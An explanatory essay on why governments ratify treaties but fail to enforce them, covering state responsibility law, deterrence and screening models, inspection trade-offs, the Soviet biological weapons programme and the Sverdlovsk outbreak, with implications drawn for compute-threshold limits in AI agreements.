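# Treaties that governments sign but do not enforce, and what they imply for AI agreements

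## What it means to sign a treaty and not enforce it

A treaty is a written agreement between governments, and international law obliges each government to keep the treaties it joins. Many treaties restrict activities carried out mostly by companies and individuals, such as making refrigerants or hunting whales, so each government that joins has to enforce the limits at home. Governments often fail to do this. *Non-enforcement* is a treaty party's failure to stop violations under its jurisdiction, whatever the reason.

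Governments can fail to enforce the treaties they sign for very different reasons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons, while its government ordered, paid for and hid a large weapons programme. China joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and outlawed CFC-11, a gas long used to make insulating foam. In the 2010s private plants in China went on producing it, and official inspections did not stop them. The two cases look similar from abroad, because in each a government had accepted a ban and the banned substance was on its territory. But more inspectors and better laboratories might have helped in China, while they would have been no use against a weapons programme run by the state itself.

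### From signature to enforcement

A government that signs a treaty has usually not yet agreed to obey it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Its only duty before ratifying is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to the treaty's obligations through *ratification*. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws it will need. A state that never signed can often join later by *accession*, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

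In everyday speech, "signed" can mean either that a state only signed a treaty or that it also consented to be bound by it. The Soviet Union, Japan and China had each consented to be bound by the treaties discussed here, so none of them could plead that it had merely signed. From that point the old rule *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) applies, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) affirms in its preamble. Under Article 27 of the convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty, so it cannot defend itself by saying that its parliament never passed the necessary statute.

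*Domestic implementation* comes next. The United Nations Environment Programme's non-binding *Guidelines on Compliance with and Enforcement of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* define it broadly as all the laws, regulations, policies and other measures that parties adopt to meet their obligations. The guidelines advise a state to check whether it is ready to comply before it ratifies, and to fix any gaps before it becomes a party. *Enforcement* follows, and includes inspecting sites, taking samples, prosecuting offenders and closing plants.

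UNEP's guidelines define "compliance" twice, once in each half, because people who work on treaties and people who enforce national laws understand the word differently. Treaty lawyers use it to mean that a government fulfills its obligations to other governments, while inspectors use it to mean that a factory obeys the law. A government can show its treaty partners a complete set of statutes while factories ignore them.

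*Defection*, a term from game theory, is a deliberate choice to break an agreement, usually in the hope that the other parties will keep complying. A government can defect at any point in this sequence, whether years after ratifying a treaty or by signing one it already plans to break.

### Four kinds of non-enforcement

In a *state-run violation*, the government itself orders the breach and hides it. Laws and inspectors make little difference, because the people who would have to enforce the rule work for the violator. The Soviet biological weapons programme was a state-run violation, not a tolerated one. Historians still argue over how much particular leaders knew, but the answer would not change this classification. Soviet whaling also belongs in this group, since state fleets made illegal catches and officials reported false figures. It is still debatable whether officials ordered the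 illegal kills directly or set production targets that crews could meet only by making them.

A *tolerated violation* is a breach by private or local actors that the government knows about, or chooses not to look for, and does not stop. The failure usually comes at the enforcement step, but it can come earlier, when a legislature passes a ban with penalties too small to deter anybody. *Incapacity* means that a government would stop the breach but lacks the means or the knowledge. UNEP's check before ratification might catch this failure. Illegal CFC-11 production in China falls somewhere between the two. Exactly where is disputed, because it depends on what local officials knew and how hard the plants were to find.

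A *contested exemption* is conduct that a party defends under an exception in the treaty and that others call a breach. The government may enforce its rules carefully, but those rules follow its own reading of the treaty. The main example is Japan's research whaling, for which Japan issued permits under a clause that allows killing whales for science. A court ruled against one of its programmes in 2014, but the status of the others remained in dispute.

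Orders, budgets, warnings that officials received, and what the government did after being informed all help to tell these apart. The table shows what evidence to expect in a clear case of each kind.

| | Orders | Budgets | Warnings | Response once informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run violation | Plans, targets or instructions that call for the banned activity | State money pays for the activity and for its concealment | Senior officials know already; they silence staff who object | Denial, cover stories, obstruction of inspectors |
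| Tolerated violation | None for the breach, perhaps informal advice to leave firms alone | Inspectors have the means to look and spend them elsewhere | Complaints or test results reach officials, who do nothing | Slow or token action, which lapses when attention fades |
| Incapacity | Genuine orders to stop the breach, which officials cannot carry out | Too little money, staff or equipment | No warning arrives, or nobody is able to check it | Requests for help, and action as the means allow |
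| Contested exemption | Open permits that cite the exception | Openly declared funding | Officials answer critics with legal argument | Defence of the practice, or a redesigned permit |

In real cases the evidence is less clear. A written order to commit the breach nearly proves that it was deliberate, but such orders tend to surface decades later, if at all, so failing to find one proves little. The government's response is much easier to observe from abroad, but it can easily mislead. An honest government that has just learned of a violation will raid the factories, but so may one that had known for years, once foreign newspapers report the story. The difference is what officials had been told before the publicity, so ignored warnings are probably the most useful of the four kinds of evidence for judging whether a government tolerated a violation or was unable to stop it.

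A government that had the means to look for a breach and chose not to has tolerated it, even if it did not know the breach was happening. Its inspection effort, relative to its means, is therefore evidence of tolerance even when nobody can find a warning it received. Different parts of a government may also know different things. A county environment office may know exactly which plant is breaking the law while the ministry in the capital does not, in which case the county is tolerating a violation that the national government is unaware of.

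*Detection*, finding that a violation is taking place somewhere, is therefore a different task from *attribution*, showing who is responsible and whether the government knew. Air samples can show that somebody is releasing a banned gas, but not whether officials knew about it.

Evidence of either sort has seldom come from the treaties themselves. At the start of the 2000s, the legal scholar Raustiala surveyed ten large environmental treaties for UNEP in *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Nearly all of them relied on parties to report on themselves, and reporting rates were low, often under 50 per cent. In more than half of the treaties, nobody formally reviewed how parties implemented their obligations; secretariats generally passed the reports on with little or no analysis. Only the Montreal Protocol then had a formal procedure for reviewing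 compliance. Raustiala attributed the scarcity of formal review to governments' sensitivity about outsiders examining their commitments. Several of these treaties have since added procedures, but the survey describes the conditions under which much non-enforcement went unnoticed.

### When a state answers for private conduct

Whether a state has broken international law is a separate question from why it did so. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). International courts treat many of these articles as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice even where no treaty applies. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. That conduct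 can be an action or an omission, and in cases of non-enforcement it is usually an omission.

In law, attribution means treating a particular act as the state's own, which is narrower than the factual sense above. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of all its organs, from the army and the courts down to provincial and municipal offices. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in their official capacity. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming the officers had acted outside their competence, because they had used their official status and the means that came with it. The same rule applies to a local environment bureau that shields an illegal factory against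 orders from the capital. The split between county and ministry is important for judging motive, but it does not relieve the state of legal responsibility.

A state is not responsible for what private persons do merely because they are its nationals or operate on its territory. Article 8 makes an exception where they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have interpreted this exception narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded and supported the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it declined to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States in general, because that would have required proof that it had effective control over the operations in which the abuses took place. Owning a company does not make a state responsible for the company's conduct either, unless the company exercises public powers or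 the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular result.

The duty of *due diligence* makes it much harder for a government to avoid responsibility by keeping its distance from violators. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change. Some participants had argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The Court answered that the question does not arise, because a state has its own duty to regulate private actors and breaches it by failing to do so. Nobody has to show that the company acted for the government.

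The duty is one of conduct, not of result. Harm alone does not put a state at fault; the state must have failed to take the measures within its power. The Court said these measures include a national system with laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and repeated from its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment that diligence includes "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". A government that passes every required law but never inspects a factory can therefore be in breach, even if no official ordered, permitted or saw the violation.

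How much diligence a state owes depends on its circumstances. The United Nations court held that the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and that a state does not meet it if it disregards plausible signs of a risk, which counts against a government that prefers not to look. Incapacity is a partial excuse. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it properly, its failure to prevent harm may not be a lack of diligence, and richer states with developed institutions have to do more than poorer ones. But the judges added that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and that the requirements grow with a country's capacity.

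Treaty drafters can also write the duty in directly. Deep-sea mining, which closely resembles a licensed risky industry, is an example. A company may mine the seabed beyond national waters (the "Area") only if a state sponsors it, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the sponsor a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains that the sponsor must use adequate means and its best possible efforts to prevent violations, with stricter diligence for riskier activities, but is not liable for every violation the company commits. The opinion notes that negotiators often choose "to ensure" when it would be unreasonable to hold a state responsible for each private violation and equally unsatisfactory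 to excuse it because the violator was private.

Advisory opinions do not bind states the way judgments bind the parties to a case, and the customary duty in the 2025 opinion concerns harm to the environment. Negotiators of a treaty on another technology would be unwise to count on a court to extend that duty to cover it.

The law applies unevenly to the four kinds of non-enforcement. In a state-run violation, the state is clearly responsible once the facts are proved, and the only difficulty is proving them. The duty of due diligence is meant to address tolerated violations, but a state that lacks the capacity to enforce a treaty may not be breaching that duty. In a contested exemption, the state's own ministry signs the permits, so the conduct is easy to attribute to the state, and the parties dispute what the treaty means.

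### Compute, training runs and thresholds

Most proposals for international limits on AI would restrict *compute*, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the processing done on them. A *training run* is the computation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second, so sixteen of them running for a week (about 600,000 seconds) perform about 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten thousand times as much computation, which would take 16,000 of these chips ten weeks at their rated speed. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely work that fast.

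Proposed AI treaties use training compute as a proxy for danger because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That draft treaty would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban them above 10^24, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four name a threshold, and their outright bans begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. In domestic regulation, 10^26 FLOP had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny by mid-2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

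Governments need accurate figures to enforce a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the United Kingdom's voluntary arrangements with developers. All three relied on companies to report their own compute figures, and none had an independent technical means of checking those figures or finding undisclosed training runs.

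## Models of why a government signs and does not enforce

Political scientists often treat non-enforcement as a choice in which a government weighs what it gains from a violation against what it risks. A small model with invented numbers can show how the choice works.

### When tolerating a violation pays

Suppose companies in a country make a product that a treaty bans, and the government could stop them. The government benefits from leaving them alone because they keep providing jobs, taxes or useful goods, and because it avoids the expense of inspectors and the political trouble of closing factories.

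The risk is that other governments will punish it, whether by imposing sanctions, abandoning the treaty or simply trusting it less. Before they can do that, somebody has to detect the violation and then show that the government is responsible. So the government tolerates the violation when

*benefit + enforcement cost saved > probability of detection × probability of attribution × penalty*

The probability of attribution is the chance that accusers can establish the government's responsibility once they have detected the violation. The product on the right is the expected penalty. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the cost saved is 5, so tolerating the violation is worth 15. Suppose also that the penalty is 50 and the probability of detection is 0.5. If the probability of attribution is 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10, and the government tolerates the violation. If the probability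 of attribution is 0.8, the expected penalty is 20, and the government enforces the treaty. The decision changes at 0.6, where both sides equal 15.

With attribution at 0.4, other governments could still change the decision by raising the probability of detection above 0.75 or the penalty above 75. But if the probability of attribution is only 0.2, even certain detection produces an expected penalty of just 10, so better satellites or air samplers will not help unless they also reveal who is responsible. Even certain exposure will not deter a government that values a secret weapons programme at 60, because the penalty is only 50.

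Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and a cautious government might enforce at a lower expected penalty than a bold one. Treating the government as one decision-maker is a bigger simplification, because a county may collect taxes from an illegal factory while any penalty falls mainly on the national government.

### Deniability and delay

*Plausible deniability* is a government's ability to deny responsibility without being proved wrong. A government can create it by avoiding written orders, leaving production to private firms, handing inspection to local offices and never asking for reports that might contain bad news. If the probability of attribution in the example were normally 0.8, the government would enforce. If these precautions reduce it to 0.4, the expected penalty falls to 10, while tolerating the violation is still worth 15. The government then gains 5 by not enforcing,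 so the precautions are worth taking if their drawbacks amount to less than 5. One drawback is that a ministry that avoids learning about illegal factories will also know less about tax fraud and fire hazards.

A government that knowingly tolerates an illegal factory on its territory can plausibly deny knowing about it, because some governments with such factories really don't know. If outsiders punished every government with an illegal factory, they would punish some that had known nothing, and many outsiders are reluctant to do that. A legal duty of due diligence makes ignorance a weaker defence.

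Delay also weakens deterrence, because the gain from a violation comes at once and the penalty may take years. The earlier example had an attribution probability of 0.8 and an expected penalty of 20. If the government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a two-year delay reduces the penalty's present value to 16.2, which is still enough to deter. A three-year delay reduces it to 14.6, and the government tolerates the violation. Politicians who expect to leave office before the penalty arrives may discount it far more heavily.

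Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, the panels that judged complaints worked slowly, and either party to a dispute could veto their recommendations. When governments replaced GATT's procedures with those of the World Trade Organization, they required panels to finish within eighteen months and made approval of retaliation automatic unless the members unanimously rejected it (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*).

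### Governments that cannot deliver

Negotiators often cannot do what they decide, although the discussion so far has assumed that governments can. Putnam (1988) made this point in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, where he compared diplomacy to a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, ministries, parties and interest groups at the other. The leader's *win-set* is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. The smaller it is, the greater the risk that the leader will make a promise the country does not keep.

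Putnam distinguished two kinds of defection from an agreement. In *voluntary defection* a government breaks its promise because it gains by doing so. In *involuntary defection* it cannot keep the promise because ratification fails. He used "ratification" for any process at home that a country needs in order to endorse or implement a deal, which is broader than the legal meaning. If a debtor government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed in this sense, even if the government has signed. An environment ministry that accepts a ban and then cannot get the provinces to apply it is in much the same position.

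His examples come mostly from trade. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised duties on some imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. A few years later, the Japanese prime minister Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles and could not keep it.

The Bonn summit of 1978 fits the simple model less well. Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. Germany and Japan had irrevocably carried out their parts more than six months before President Carter acted on oil. Carter kept his word even though he had little left to gain from it and the policy was unpopular in Congress. According to Putnam, reneging would have done serious political and diplomatic damage, and a faction inside the American government had wanted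 the policy from the start. During the negotiations, the other governments had worried much more about whether Carter could deliver than about whether he would cheat. The penalty in the model therefore has to include lost reputation, and a violation can benefit one part of a government while harming another.

Outsiders may be unable to tell voluntary defection from involuntary defection, and Putnam noted that a negotiator might pass off the first as the second. This is a form of plausible deniability in which the government admits the violation but denies that it could have prevented it. A negotiator who has failed to deliver once is less credible the next time, but the excuse is still tempting for a government that expects to receive foreign money to fix its supposed incapacity.

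### Managing non-compliance or punishing it

Scholars disagree about how common deliberate noncompliance is. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments only infrequently violate a treaty on purpose. Officials have little time to reweigh the costs and benefits of every rule, so they tend to follow the rules they have. Governments also join treaties by consent, usually after long negotiations that adapt the terms to their interests. And they feel some obligation to obey the law, since otherwise they would have little reason to spend years arguing over the wording.

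In this view, apparent cheating usually has a more innocent cause. Treaty language is often ambiguous, and governments can read it differently in good faith. Some governments lack the staff, money or expertise to regulate their own companies. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption as required, and an expert group concluded that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without help. Large economic changes also take time, so early violations may later disappear. Chayes and Chayes compared treaties to motorway speed limits, which the police enforce loosely but do not abandon. They wanted to keep violations at a tolerable level, and preferred to do so by settling disputes, giving aid and making behaviour more visible rather than by imposing sanctions, which they considered costly, hard to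 organise and of doubtful effect.

Downs and colleagues called this the managerial school, since its members see non-compliance as a problem to manage. Their own view, that of the enforcement school, is that governments will break demanding agreements unless they expect punishment. They accepted that compliance was generally high but disputed what could be inferred from it. In their analogy, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras whose rehearsals the board has cut make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra that rehearses less can choose easier music. Governments can likewise choose easy treaties, so a good record of keeping them is weak evidence of whether they would keep hard ones.

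Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its *depth*, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and the treaty cuts both tariffs equally. If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a number of periods before cooperating again. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. A 5 per cent cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumptions such as a 5 per cent interest rate, but the relationship between depth and punishment holds wherever both sides gain from a treaty and each would gain more by cheating on it.

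Downs and colleagues then looked for deep treaties without enforcement and found few. SALT I, a 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood. SALT II left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade commitments did become deeper, but governments strengthened enforcement too. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that some treaties did not fit this pattern. Those that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War required large reductions and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suspected that the change in the Soviet political system explained those cuts better than the treaties did, but that is difficult to prove.

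Downs and colleagues also found violations that no one could blame on confusion or poverty. Under the Washington naval treaty, the most ambitious arms control agreement of the interwar years, Japan built warships far larger than it announced; the battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced. The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. In the decision model, the penalty was therefore close to zero, so a higher probability of detection would have achieved little. GATT members mostly broke the rules because domestic industries demanded protection. Downs and colleagues suggested that leaders deliberately keep penalties in trade agreements moderate because each expects to need to break the rules at some point.

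Chayes and Chayes, of the managerial school, agreed that governments choose treaties that suit them, but saw this as one reason treaties work. They added that negotiation can change what a government thinks its interests are, and that an agreement that starts out weak may become stricter later. For example, the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts to an earlier convention that had none, and its members soon replaced its 50 per cent reduction with a complete phase-out. Chayes and Chayes argued elsewhere that a high chance of discovery can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a violator who expects to be caught expects to gain less.

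Both schools relied on a compliance record that some governments had falsified. In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes wrote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with its quotas and that whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. Soviet catch records that came to light later contradict the claim of full compliance. Undetected violations count as compliance, so the record probably looks best where governments are most successful at hiding them. This weakens any claim about how rare deliberate cheating is.

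The decision model can accommodate both schools by treating incapacity as a very high cost of enforcement. Suppose a government gains nothing from a violation but would have to spend 30 to stop it. If the penalty is 50 and the probability of detection is 0.5, the expected penalty is 25 even when attribution is certain, so threats will not work. Aid that lowers the cost to 5 will work even if the probability of attribution is 0.4, because the expected penalty is then 10. The same aid does much less with an unwilling government. In the original example, the government gains 10 from the violation and faces an expected penalty of 10, so paying its whole enforcement cost of 5 would only make it indifferent. Donors therefore need to distinguish unwilling governments from incapable ones, which is difficult because both have every reason to ask for aid.

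### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the willing?

The orchestra argument is about which governments join, and the decision model can include that choice too. Signing itself often brings a reward, such as investment, aid or praise. Suppose a government outside the treaty faces no penalty, so staying out and letting the violation continue is worth 15. Signing and enforcing is worth only the reward. Signing and tolerating the violation is worth the reward plus 15, minus the expected penalty. The best choice in each row is in bold.

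| Reward for signing | Probability of attribution | Stay out | Sign and tolerate | Sign and enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4 | 15 | **17** | 12 |
| 12 | 0.8 | **15** | 7 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 15 | **25** | 20 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 15 | 15 | **20** |

When attribution is weak, both governments sign and neither enforces. When it is strong, the government with the larger reward begins to enforce and the other stays out. Every member then complies, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of only one government. Researchers call the effect on the government that begins to enforce *constraining*, and the effect of keeping the other out *screening*. Statistics that only compare members with non-members cannot separate the two effects.

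Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, carried out one of the first large tests, covering 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better ratings than countries that had not, though violations were common among those that had ratified. When she used statistical models to allow for economic development, war, democracy and other influences, she found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and several for which it seemed to be associated with worse ones. In fully democratic countries, however, ratification was associated with better practices.

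Hathaway did not conclude that the treaties cause abuse, since abusive governments may be more eager to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. But she thought the treaties might sometimes do harm by relieving pressure for real change. Where monitoring is weak and outside pressure to join is strong, a government can get the reward for signing at almost no risk. This case corresponds to the "sign and tolerate" column of the table.

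In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, the political scientist Beth Simmons accepts that some governments ratify human rights treaties gambling that they will face little pressure to comply, but argues that they are not typical. Combining statistics with case studies, she finds that ratification improves practices on average, mainly because people inside the country who have a stake in the rights can demand that the government keep its word. In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) point to evidence that the treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies and in countries with active civil societies, and may fail with the worst abusers. Because an average improvement is compatible with such failures, it offers little reassurance to anyone designing a treaty against secret violations by closed states, where citizens have few ways to hold the government to its promise.

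Economic data allow a closer look at screening. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, a member can permanently promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had made this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for measurable economic and political differences.

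von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed those data, which follow up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries bound by Article VIII had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and other countries in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before the promise. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell sharply, from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF encouraged members to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions, so it was partly choosing countries that already complied.

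To separate the two effects, von Stein estimated a country's decision to sign and its later decision to restrict payments together, and allowed the unmeasured influences on the two decisions to be related. One such influence might be a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. She found that the unmeasured influences that led countries to sign also made them considerably less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, the estimated effect of the promise fell to about 13 percentage points, and she concluded that the legal obligation itself had little constraining power.

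*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) replies that treaties can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that intends to comply when it signs may still face temptations later, and its promise can help it resist them. A government may also improve its policies early because it plans to sign, in which case some of the improvement before signature is an effect of the treaty. The paper also objects that one of von Stein's variables identified countries that had already signed, and so predicted signature perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable. It traces most of the gap between 27 and 13 points to other choices, above all how each study accounted for the time since a country last had restrictions.

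Simmons and Hopkins then took 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year and looked for similar periods without a signing. They matched the pairs exactly on how often the country had imposed restrictions in the first four years, and closely on many other features, including openness to foreign capital and GATT membership as signs of political will. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

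That interval is wide, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, which were von Stein's main concern. But even her own method produced an effect of about 13 percentage points. Simmons and Hopkins noted that this would roughly halve a country's chance of restoring restrictions a year after lifting them, from 24 to 11 per cent. The promise probably did constrain governments to some degree, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

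The contrast between the IMF results and Hathaway's fits the decision model. Restrictions on payments are official policies and easy to learn about, so they are almost certain to be detected and attributed, and investors can react quickly. Torture, by contrast, happens in secret, and governments deny it. The political scientist Dai contrasts most human rights bodies with the nuclear non-proliferation regime, whose organisation carries out routine and special inspections. But neither group of studies measured how well governments enforce treaties against private companies, so applying the results to factories or data centres is extrapolation.

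### Why governments resist inspection

Even governments that want a military treaty to work often refuse inspectors, sometimes for reasons other than hiding violations. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to assure other governments that a country is complying, but inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn where its air defences are and how an enemy could attack it. An agreement is possible only if the inspected country can safely give the minimum access that would satisfy the other side. If inspectors need to see eight of ten buildings and the army can safely open only six, there will be no agreement, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

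After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's government obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, which many foreign officials took as proof that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, who use Iraq as one of their cases, argue that the government also feared inspections would reveal information its enemies might use to attack it. Refusing an inspection is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, and a government that is cheating can use security as an excuse, just as it can claim to be unable to comply.

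In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply the idea to technology with both civilian and military uses. Nearly all technology has both to some degree, so they ask how hard it is to tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. When military and civilian versions look alike from outside, inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation. When the technology is deeply integrated, looking closely exposes many other secrets, commercial as well as military. Agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold, because inspectors then need a great deal of access, and all of it puts other secrets at risk.

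An agreement on advanced AI chips looks difficult to verify for two reasons. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a military system, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside the data centre. But an inspector with full access could see many customers' private data and copy a model worth billions of dollars. Governments would find an agreement easier to accept if inspectors could check how much computation a data centre had performed without seeing what it computed.

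## Soviet biological weapons: defectors, archives and inspections

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), ratified it and, while a member, ran the largest germ weapons programme any country has had. Western governments had grounds for suspicion by 1979, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1992. No foreign inspectors are known to have entered the military laboratories at the centre of the programme.

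### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, was proposing a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then diplomats had always discussed them together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty, but changed its position in 1971 and settled the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 statement to the US Congress, says that the two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

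The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. It lets them hold germs and toxins in types and quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes, because vaccine makers and hospitals need them. The same fermenter can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what it is for and how much it makes. The convention gives nobody the right to inspect it. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975. When the Soviet government ratified it, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons.

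The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion. Senior academicians had written to the committee that year, promising that genetic methods could produce weapons that older techniques could not. They seem to have been competing for money for molecular genetics, and the Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published a 900-page history of the programme in 2012, could not establish what the weapons were for or whom they would have targeted.

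Until mid-1971, US agencies used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports, including a claim that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme. The 2012 history calls this "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with former officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention the deception, but they begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision, so they are weak evidence either way.

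The enlarged programme drew on laboratories and plants in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and on Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government founded in 1973. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight sites were "mobilisation" plants, which could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. An inspector who visited such a plant in peacetime might have found little more than spare equipment.

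Few people inside the Soviet programme were in a position to know that their government was breaking a treaty. Each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories. Local people were told that the institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian. Staff with some access to secrets were told that the rest was defence against enemy germ weapons. Only people with a higher clearance were officially told that the work was offensive, and at the virology institute in Koltsovo this meant 30 people out of 4,200. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only a child could have failed to understand. But those who guessed may not have known that the convention banned the work. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that the convention had entered into force but did not print the treaty's main articles, and scientists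 at Biopreparat later said that nobody had told them about it.

### Sverdlovsk, an outbreak with two explanations

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where most of the victims fell ill. Western governments suspected that the facility had accidentally released spores, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

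People can catch anthrax from infected animals, so the official story was believable. A pathologist can usually tell whether a patient inhaled anthrax or ate it, but the KGB had removed the hospital records and foreign scientists could not visit. Soviet health officials presented the meat story to diplomats in Geneva and to scientists in the United States between 1986 and 1988. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found it plausible. He later led the team that disproved it.

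The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow six or seven times. The Soviet Foreign Ministry answered that the Americans were harming the convention, or destroying détente. In the same years the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of making weapons from fungal toxins. That accusation, which later research did not support, probably made the one about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

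Even proof of a leak would not have shown that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, because a country may legally grow anthrax to test vaccines, and a laboratory doing so can have an accident. Its accusers needed evidence of the facility's purpose or of how much anthrax it made, which the outbreak did not provide.

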